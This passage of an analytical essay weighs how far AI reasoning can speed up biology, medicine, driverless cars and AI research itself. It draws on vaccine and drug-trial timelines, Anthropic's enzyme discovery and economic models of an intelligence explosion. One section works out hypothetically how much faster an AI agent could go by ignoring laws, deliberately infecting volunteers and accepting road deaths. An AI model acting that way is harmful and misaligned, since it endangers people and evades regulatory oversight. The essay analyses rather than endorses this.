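| They also produce small RNAs when transferred to *E. coli* bacteria | A new experiment by Anthropic's scientists |
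| Whether the enzyme is active and what the system does | Still unknown |

A biologist named Mestre disputes how new the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that his team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched its work. He said the team had studied the system for four years, but it had not yet published its findings. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!* reports that Mestre asked whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly drew on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to such records.

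*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own paper on the system by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence for the company's account. The search records show that Claude examined the DNA sequence directly and recognised the unusual repeats. This makes it plausible that the agent found the pattern for itself, but it doesn't rule out that something in its training made it more likely to look there. Outsiders would need access to the training data to check.

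The evidence for the pattern was already in the databases, whoever saw it first. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had described a reverse transcriptase of this kind in one virus, along with the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the second gene. This supports the view that existing data contain discoveries that people have missed for lack of time or attention.

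Spotting a system in a database is only the beginning of studying it, so comparing Claude's 21 hours with the Copenhagen team's four years would be misleading. To find out what ART does, scientists still have to test whether the enzyme works, whether it uses the small RNAs and how the virus benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that ART could lead to new gene therapies, which would also need clinical trials.

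## Medicine and other fields where trials take months or years

A gene therapy must be tested in people before doctors can use it, and these trials usually take much longer than the laboratory work. Some of the delay is physical, because a body needs time to respond to a treatment. Some is statistical, because researchers have to wait until enough patients have fallen ill or recovered to tell a real effect from chance. The rest is institutional, and includes raising money, finding volunteers and getting permission. How much a better reasoner could speed up medicine depends on how much of the delay each cause accounts for.

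### From a genetic sequence to a vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the fact-checking site Gigafact reports that Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days later. According to Moderna's *Phase 3 study being conducted in collaboration with NIH and BARDA*, the company completed the first batch for human trials on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. A large trial began on 27 July. Moderna applied for authorisation on 30 November, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted it on 18 December.

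| Stage | Days | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 | Thinking |
| Making the first batch | 25 | Physical |
| Testing and shipping the batch | 17 | Physical and institutional |
| From shipment to the first dose | 21 | Institutional |
| Small trials, until the large one began | 133 | Physical and institutional |
| Large trial, until the application | 126 | Statistical and physical |
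| FDA review | 18 | Institutional |
| Total | 342 | |

An agent that designed the vaccine instantly would have finished in 340 days instead of 342. That two-day saving understates the value of thinking, because a better reasoner might also have shortened the years of earlier research that made such a quick design possible. People also had to plan each trial and analyse its results, and the dates don't show how much of the time was spent on that work rather than on waiting.

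In the first small trial, 45 healthy adults received two injections 28 days apart at one of three doses, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service. The antibody response takes about two more weeks to develop fully, so roughly 42 of the 133 days went to waiting for the body to respond. In the remaining time, researchers tried higher doses, chose one, started a second trial and prepared a third with 30,000 people.

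The final review was short, although the FDA assigned specialists to check the factories and the integrity of the data as well as the vaccine (FDA, 2020). Eliminating the review would have shortened the process by 5%.

### Waiting for people to fall ill

In Moderna's large trial, half of the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and the researchers waited for some of them to catch COVID-19 in daily life. Moderna planned its final analysis for when 151 volunteers had fallen ill, with interim analyses at 53 and 106 cases. It scheduled the analyses by number of cases rather than by date because volunteers who are never exposed to the virus provide no evidence about whether the vaccine works.

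How long the trial takes depends on how fast the disease is spreading. Suppose that 0.5% of unvaccinated volunteers fall ill each month and that the vaccine prevents 94% of cases. A trial with 15,000 people in each group would then record about 80 cases a month and reach 151 cases in just under two months. If only 0.1% fall ill each month, the same trial takes more than nine months. Infections rose so quickly in the autumn of 2020 that the actual trial already had 95 cases at its first analysis in November, 90 of them in the placebo group.

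Moderna could have shortened this wait by enrolling more people, but not to less than six weeks. The trial counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose, which came 28 days after the first.

A trial of a very effective vaccine also needs fewer cases. The FDA wanted evidence that the vaccine prevented more than 30% of illness. Finding at most one vaccinated person among the first 20 cases would have been strong evidence of this, because a vaccine with only 30% efficacy would produce such a lopsided result in about one in 2,700 trials.

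Twenty cases would have been far too few to establish much about safety, however. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 5,000. The FDA also asked that half of the volunteers be observed for at least two months after their last dose, since some side effects take weeks to appear. Making a vaccine more effective doesn't reduce the number of people or the time needed to check its safety.

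### What challenge trials would have changed

In a challenge trial, researchers expose volunteers to a virus instead of waiting for them to catch it in daily life. British researchers ran the first one for COVID-19 in 2021, and 18 of 34 unvaccinated young adults became infected. At that rate, a trial with 50 vaccinated and 50 unvaccinated people would produce about 26 infections in the unvaccinated group within two weeks. The vaccine needs six weeks to take effect, so researchers would have had an answer after eight weeks, compared with the 16 weeks between the start of Moderna's large trial and its first analysis.

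The saving could have been larger if the challenge trial had begun in the spring, but researchers would first have had to produce a suitable batch of virus and find a safe dose. The volunteers would also have been young and healthy, so the result might not have applied to the old people most at risk. Detecting rarer side effects would still have required vaccinating thousands of other people.

Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines and arguably should have taken about two. Nine months is the time from Moderna's first dose to its authorisation. Two months from that dose would have been mid-May, less than three weeks after the end of the six weeks the vaccine needs to take effect. To meet that date, regulators would have had to accept much less evidence on safety and rely on either antibody levels as a proxy for protection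 or a challenge trial prepared in advance. This might still have been the right decision, because COVID-19 was killing more than 10,000 people a day by December.

Earlier authorisation would have helped fewer people than these figures suggest, because the doses didn't exist yet. Moderna (2020) expected to deliver about 20 million doses by the end of December. The company later told the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) that it had delivered 17.8 million, enough for 8.9 million people, and aimed to reach 300 million by the end of July. Production had doubled since late 2020, and the company hoped to double it again by April. The supply delay was therefore shrinking quickly, but no analysis of trial data could have removed it.

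### A drug that AI designed

Most diseases progress more slowly than COVID-19. Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. The company's software identified the protein TNIK as a promising target and then generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. In its own comparison, Insilico Medicine (2026) says that this stage conventionally takes two and a half to four years, while its projects average 12 to 18 months, with only 60 to 200 molecules made and tested in each.

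Drugs then go through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests its effectiveness in more patients. Rentosertib's phase I trial included 78 healthy volunteers. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the phase IIa trial, an early, small form of phase II. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received what.

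The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

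The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging but uncertain. Combining the two intervals gives a range of roughly −11 to 248 millilitres, which includes zero. The best result of three groups also tends to overstate the true benefit. If the true benefit were half as large and patients varied as much as they did here, a trial would need about 170 patients per group to detect it. The phase III trial will treat a total of 320 patients for 52 weeks.

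According to *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug discovered and designed*, Insilico's account of the trial, enrolment began in April 2023 and the last patient's final visit was in August 2024. A 12-week treatment therefore took 16 months to test, mostly because 21 hospitals needed about a year to find 71 suitable patients. At that pace, finding 320 patients for the next trial would take nearly five years, so it will need many more hospitals or much faster enrolment.

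Another two years separate that last visit from the planned start of phase III. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) gives an estimated start date of 30 August 2026 from the trial registry. The gap is this long even though the company skipped the larger phase II trial that would normally come next in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. Better planning and more money could have shortened the gap, but they can't shorten the 52 weeks of treatment that follow. Lung capacity is already a quicker proxy for survival, which is typically two to four years after diagnosis.

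### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

The most widely used count of AI-discovered drugs dates from 2024. *Redefining drug discovery* reports its main result, that 21 of the 24 molecules to complete phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded. This is 88%, compared with 40% to 65% for drugs in general. In phase II, about 40% succeeded, close to the historical average, but the sample was even smaller.

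If both rates are right, a company has to start about three AI-discovered molecules for each one that gets through phase II, instead of four to six. That would save money and require fewer volunteers, although each trial would take as long as before. But the phase I rate is based on only 24 molecules, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 97%, so the true advantage over ordinary drugs could be small.

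The comparison may also be unfair. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review that still relies on the same count, cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI projects work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whoever designs the molecule. Companies also have some freedom to choose which drugs they describe as discovered by AI, and they have more reason to describe a drug that way when its results are promising. Of the 75 molecules that had entered trials since 2015, 67 were still in trials in 2023, so most had no final outcome yet.

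A drug can succeed in phase I and still be abandoned. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* gives the example of DSP-1181, which its developers dropped after phase I although it seemed safe. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped a cancer project after a competitor's data suggested that the approach didn't work well. At least two AI-designed drugs, rentosertib and Generate:Biomedicines' antibody GB-0895, have reached phase III. IntuitionLabs dates the GB-0895 trial to December 2025.

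AI has therefore shortened the stage before human trials, but there is little evidence that it has shortened the trials. The 2026 review puts the three trial phases at 10.8 years on average for cancer drugs. If AI cuts the search for a candidate to 18 months, from a previous range of 2.5 to 4 years, the search and the trials together take 8% to 17% less time.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei expects a much larger effect from future systems. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He proposes judging what they could do by the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. Just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, a laboratory may gain little from more intelligence.

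He lists five things that can limit the returns.

| Limiting factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without a larger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system, so nobody can predict it far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits |
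| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei thinks these factors severely limit a very intelligent system at first, but that it gradually finds ways around all of them except the physical laws. For example, it might develop a cell test to replace a slow animal test, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. He therefore predicts that AI could produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

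Amodei bases the tenfold speed-up on his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new method of measuring or changing living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. He argues that talent limits their number, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

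This is a good argument for more discoveries, and Anthropic's search for unusual repeats in old DNA data gives it some support. It is weaker for treatments. Amodei says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect could take about a year from start to finish. A large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but it shortens the time they must be treated only if the benefit appears early. A trial might show within 12 weeks that a drug quickly reverses lung scarring, but a drug that only prevented further scarring would still need about a year of testing in patients, which is Amodei's estimate for the whole process.

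The COVID-19 vaccines support Amodei's forecast in one respect, because they were developed much faster than earlier vaccines. The fastest of those, against mumps, took about four years in the 1960s, and most took a decade or more. Governments and companies achieved much of the speed-up with money, overlapping stages and a method that suited the problem, without superhuman reasoning. Amodei is still very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not everything will work the first time.

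### Minds far above the human level

*Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, objects that Amodei underrates what a system far more intelligent than any human could do. In replies to readers, its author argues that people differ widely in intelligence even though all brains are tightly constrained by physics, so the upper limit on intelligence is probably much higher. Such a system might find ways around delays that seem fundamental to us. Readers also discussed whether short physical laws make most experiments unnecessary in principle.

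The discussion also quotes an interview with the journalist Ross Douthat in which Amodei says that extra intelligence keeps helping in chess, but that in biology "at some level you just have to try things". He also says that an AI with no concern for humans could perhaps build its own society of factories on Mars, but that there is a maximum speed for improving human society humanely. He may therefore think that radically fast progress is possible but undesirable.

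The critics are right that Amodei doesn't explain why the returns should diminish so soon above the level of the best humans, but they don't say how a smarter system would shorten any particular wait. The most plausible way is to find a better proxy. Ageing is the hardest case, because a direct test of whether a drug extends life could take decades. Amodei notes that we might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without being able to tell.

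To find a blood test that predicts how long people will live, an agent could use existing studies instead of waiting years for new data. UK Biobank, for example, has stored samples from half a million volunteers since 2006 and records their deaths. But a marker can predict death without causing it, as grey hair does, so the agent would still have to change the marker in some people and wait to see whether they lived longer, unless it understood the mechanism well enough to be sure they would.

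### Self-driving cars

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue almost the opposite of the LessWrong post. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* summarises their comparison of self-driving cars with AlphaZero, the chess program that learned by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have also improved through repeated practice, but over decades rather than hours, because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each version can learn on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in other fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

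In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race of about 140 miles for driverless vehicles, and none got farther than about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar race the following year. Google started its driverless car project, now called Waymo, in 2009 and opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By then its cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, about four times as many as in August 2024.

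That first public service came 16 years after the desert race, but safety explains only part of the delay. For much of that time, the software couldn't recognise what was on the road reliably enough. Transformer mentions that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, or some 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Even allowing for what teenagers already know about the world, a much better learner would presumably have needed far fewer than 20 million miles.

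Proving that a car is safe is a separate problem, and here Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no more dangerous than human drivers, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, however quickly the software had learned to drive. A thousand cars each driving 200 miles a day would take more than three years to cover that distance, while a hundred thousand would take less than two weeks.

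The larger fleet is faster but much riskier. Suppose the cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers, and investigators need two weeks after the first death to establish that the software was at fault. In that time, a fleet of a hundred thousand could cause about 30 deaths, while a fleet of a thousand would have about a one in three chance of causing another death. A cautious company therefore enlarges its fleet in stages and waits for results at each stage.

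Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A single accident can still end a project. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

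### What an agent could gain by ignoring the rules

Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI respects the law and doesn't harm people. An agent without those scruples could avoid some delays but not others.

| Delay | Kind | Could an agent escape it by ignoring the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the FDA | Institutional | Yes |
| Waiting for infections | Statistical | Mostly, by exposing people deliberately |
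| Six weeks for a two-dose vaccine to take effect | Physical | No |
| Finding patients with a rare lung disease | Institutional and physical | Partly, because it could skip permissions but would still have to find them |
| A year of treatment to see whether scarring slows | Physical | No, except with a quicker proxy |
| 250 million miles of test driving | Statistical | Yes, with a huge fleet and no concern for deaths |

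Moderna took 2 days to design its vaccine and 25 to make the first batch. Allowing 42 days for the vaccine to take effect and 14 to test it by deliberate infection, an agent that skipped everything else would have learned whether the vaccine worked in 83 days instead of 342, about four times as fast. It would have known much less about side effects, but that would be a small loss to an agent that didn't care about them.

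Some institutional delays exist because other people need convincing. A superhuman agent might be justifiably sure that a drug works long before it could prove this to a regulator who can't follow its reasoning. That would be enough if it needed only the knowledge, but to get doctors to prescribe the drug, factories to make it or passengers to get into the car, it would need evidence they accepted. A reputation for ignoring the rules would make them harder to convince.

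## Estimates of how far data and experiments limit AI progress

AI research avoids most of the delays that slow medical research, such as waiting for cells to grow or volunteers to fall ill. Researchers can also copy a digital experiment exactly and run it again. But large experiments can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a company has a limited number of chips. AI research is a good test of how far thinking can replace experiments because its main physical limit is computing power, or "compute", which economists can count and price.

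If AI systems take over AI research, they may design better systems, which then do better research. Forecasters call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it makes progress faster and faster without more chips. Sceptics reply that the systems would run short of compute for experiments, or of data to learn new skills from.

### A ceiling set by compute

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. The usual one in this debate is

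speed of progress = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, human or artificial, both as multiples of today's amounts. The weight a sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. The lower ρ is, the harder the replacement.

Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the formula approaches a^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so adding researchers could never make progress more than 32 times as fast as it is today. With ρ = −0.5, the ceiling is 4. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes √(K × L), which has no ceiling.

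| Speed of progress with compute fixed | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| ρ = 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

A ceiling of a 32-fold speedup would still allow ten years of progress at today's pace in less than four months. But ideas usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress at the ceiling would slow again unless the company bought more chips.

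Tom Davidson discusses this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, had used an estimate from US manufacturing equivalent to −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6.

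The ceiling is very sensitive to the choice of weights, which Davidson assumes are equal throughout and treats as less important than ρ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute therefore has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6.

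### Why the ceiling may be higher

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, and in that range the formula gives almost the same answer whatever ρ is. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 41% at ρ = 0, by 40% at −0.2 and by 37% at −0.5. A study would need extremely precise data to tell these values of ρ apart, yet they lead to completely different predictions for a millionfold increase in labour.

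Davidson also argues that bottlenecks weaken as producers reorganise. A factory that doubles its staff but keeps the same machines gains little output over a year, but over decades its owners find methods that make better use of the extra people. Estimates of ρ over longer periods do tend to be closer to zero. He suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks, though they might need experiments to learn which new methods work.

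The economic estimates also consider the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. These are only guesses, but extra talent may well help more than extra staff when chips are scarce, because talented researchers waste fewer experiments.

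Davidson argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a system of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of that ability. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed.

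The rapid growth in the number of researchers over the same period weakens that reply. If a shortage of experiments was already holding researchers back, we would also expect to see steady progress with fewer large experiments and far more people.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will at some point bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. He thinks values of ρ in this range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests they matter sooner, since with a thousandfold increase in labour, progress is already three times as fast with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.2.

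### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and labour can substitute for each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace people with compute, they should have bought much more compute per employee as its relative price fell.

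The measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and there is no ceiling, but if σ is below 1, there is one.

Their first model, which counts raw compute, gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour would be good substitutes. Their second model counts the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can afford. Because frontier models grew so quickly, each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. This model gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

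The same records therefore support either no ceiling or a complete bottleneck, depending on what researchers need. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. In one check, they calculated the price of compute differently, and the first model gave 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar to their main result, but the main result is above 1, whereas 0.89 would imply a ceiling of roughly 300 with equal weights.

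The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two papers may define these categories differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over the decade, but in that case both estimates could be badly wrong.

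### Whether the loop sustains itself

Even without a ceiling, progress can slow because ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with the return to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research and need no experiments, a return above 1 makes progress accelerate, because each improvement supplies more than enough extra research for the next.

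Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated a return of 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists these alongside other estimates. The required return is considerably higher if research also needs compute. If ρ = 0 and compute has a weight of two thirds, Whitfill and Wu's model requires a return above 3 when compute is fixed, because only a third of the growth in labour carries over into research. The wide ranges around Ho and Whitfill's estimates support their call for experiments instead of more statistics of this kind.

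Cunningham and colleagues calculated the current strength of the loop. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimated that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold. They assumed that a 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency has the same effect. They estimated the return to research at 1, which means that after such a gain, research effort must be 2.7 times as large to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. For the 6.5-point rise to provide that extra effort, each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

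Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each index point adds from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the gain was about 9% per point. At that rate, a rise of 6.5 points increases research effort only 1.8-fold. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

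They think the engineers overestimated their gain, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that software efficiency triples every year, and one estimate they list is a tenfold increase. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the loop already sustains itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the paper's economists, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note and said it couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

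One experiment suggests that extra work by AI agents soon brings diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors' improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and better agents or instructions might do much better.

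In Tadepalli's model, the loop has two requirements. AI systems must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or people will slow them down. They must also do those tasks with less and less compute, or there will be too few of them. He estimates the return at 3.45 for the first requirement and 1.07 for the second, barely above the threshold of 1. When he varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

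He also calculated that knowing how fast AI systems are becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

Compute doesn't have to stay fixed for long, since revenue from more capable systems buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that in a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to runaway growth within six years. This loop is slower than one that runs on software alone, because factories and power stations take time to build.

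### Skills that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects AI to become excellent at AI research without becoming good at much else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed argues that automated researchers confined to a data centre would keep raising their test scores while learning little about how to cure a disease or run a large company.

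Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI companies now improve their models largely by building practice environments, and one supplier describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to correct a single observed failure. Reed takes this as a sign that skills don't transfer easily between tasks.

Reed adds that the data needed to practice most kinds of work doesn't exist. Programmers publish their code, so the internet contains the actual product of their work, but for negotiating, fighting or managing it contains mainly descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more sample-efficient learner wouldn't help, because it can't learn from data that nobody has collected.

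Simulations wouldn't fill the gap either. An AI can't tell whether its simulation of a task is realistic unless it has access to the task itself. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known set of programming problems. If graders are this unreliable in programming, where checking is comparatively easy, they are likely to be worse elsewhere. Some facts also don't exist until somebody acts. Customers may not know whether they want a product until they see it, so even a perfect simulator would lack that information.

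Reed is right that no reasoner can recover facts that left no trace in its data, but his claim about practice is too strong. GPT-6 Astra may have practised on similar games, but it still worked out the rules of new ARC-AGI-3 games as it played. Reading descriptions of a skill also helps somewhat. A person who has read ten books on negotiation still has much to learn, but probably needs less real practice than someone who has read none.

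The argument also applies mainly to an AI that stays in the data centre. An AI that can act in the world can collect the missing data, and its sample efficiency determines how long that takes. Reed answers that automated researchers couldn't develop such a sample-efficient learner in isolation, because they would have no realistic problems to test it on.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published in September, defends the opposite view. It divides shortages of data into three kinds.

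| Shortage | What is missing | Expected effect on a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind the company already has | Insignificant |
| Quality | Better examples of skills the data already covers | Slower progress above the human level |
| Coverage | Examples of skills the data leaves out | Slower progress early on |

Forethought argues that the quantity of data matters little, because better software by definition achieves the same results with less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment, but each experiment needs its own compute.

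Data quality is a bigger problem. Companies now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work or by copying complex software that people have built. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they would have to produce better examples themselves, for instance by working on a problem for a long time and then training their successors to reach the same answer quickly. This works best when they can check the answer.

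Lack of training data becomes a problem when AI systems invent new techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs. A new technique would come with only a few AI-written reports, too few for an inefficient learner to master it. Forethought calls the resulting delay a "paradigm tax".

Forethought expects these limits to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, because they slow every step by about the same proportion. For example, if successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and poor data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before.

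That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If missing data made the first step twice as long, the second four times as long and the third eight times as long, all three would take 24 months. A fixed delay would also eventually end the acceleration. If every new system needed a one-month trial with real users, no step could take less than a month. Forethought gives reasons to think that AI systems can incur the paradigm tax only once, by becoming better learners, but it has no data on how the handicap would change from one step to the next.

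Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made an explosion take more than twice as long. This guess doesn't cover the period before the explosion, when companies are still trying to automate AI research. Forethought concedes that data could delay that stage significantly, particularly if skills learned in practice environments continue to transfer poorly to other tasks. Reed made a similar point to Transformer, arguing that research depends on experience nobody has written down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. The two sides therefore disagree less about the next few years than about what follows.

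### The comparison with human learning

Forethought mainly answers Reed by arguing that learning algorithms transfer between fields even though trained networks don't. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved in hunter-gatherers but can also learn string theory. An AI that invented an efficient way to learn digital tasks could therefore use it to learn other jobs from a modest amount of real data.

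The distinction is a good one, but the machine examples show only that an algorithm can be general, not that it needs little data. AlphaZero relied on a perfect simulator and millions of games, and transformers need very large collections of images or sounds to learn from.

Humans are the only example of a learner that is both general and efficient. They prove that such a learner is possible, but not that anyone could develop one in a data centre. Evolution tested brains in the physical world over hundreds of millions of years before people applied them to abstract problems. The AI would have to start with abstract problems and then move to the physical world, and the human case provides no evidence about whether that would work.

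Forethought replies that AI companies have advantages over evolution. Evolution did not select brains for their ability to do physics, whereas a company can deliberately look for algorithms that transfer. It could develop a learning method on mathematics and programming, test it on accounting software and unfamiliar computer games, and then try it on a few physical tasks. This plan is sensible and weakens Reed's objection that the researchers would have no realistic problems, but it gives up the assumption that they work in isolation. Each physical test takes its own time, and nobody knows how many rounds they would need.

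People also learn slowly when feedback is slow. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because the car responds immediately to every turn of the wheel. Learning to run a company for 20 years takes much longer, and experienced managers still disagree about how to do it. An AI that matched human sample efficiency would face the same difficulty unless it could learn from the records of many companies at once.

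### Four months of recordings

Forethought illustrates how quickly an efficient learner could get its data by imagining 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing cameras on their heads. Within four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience of every job (1,000 people times four months is 333 years).

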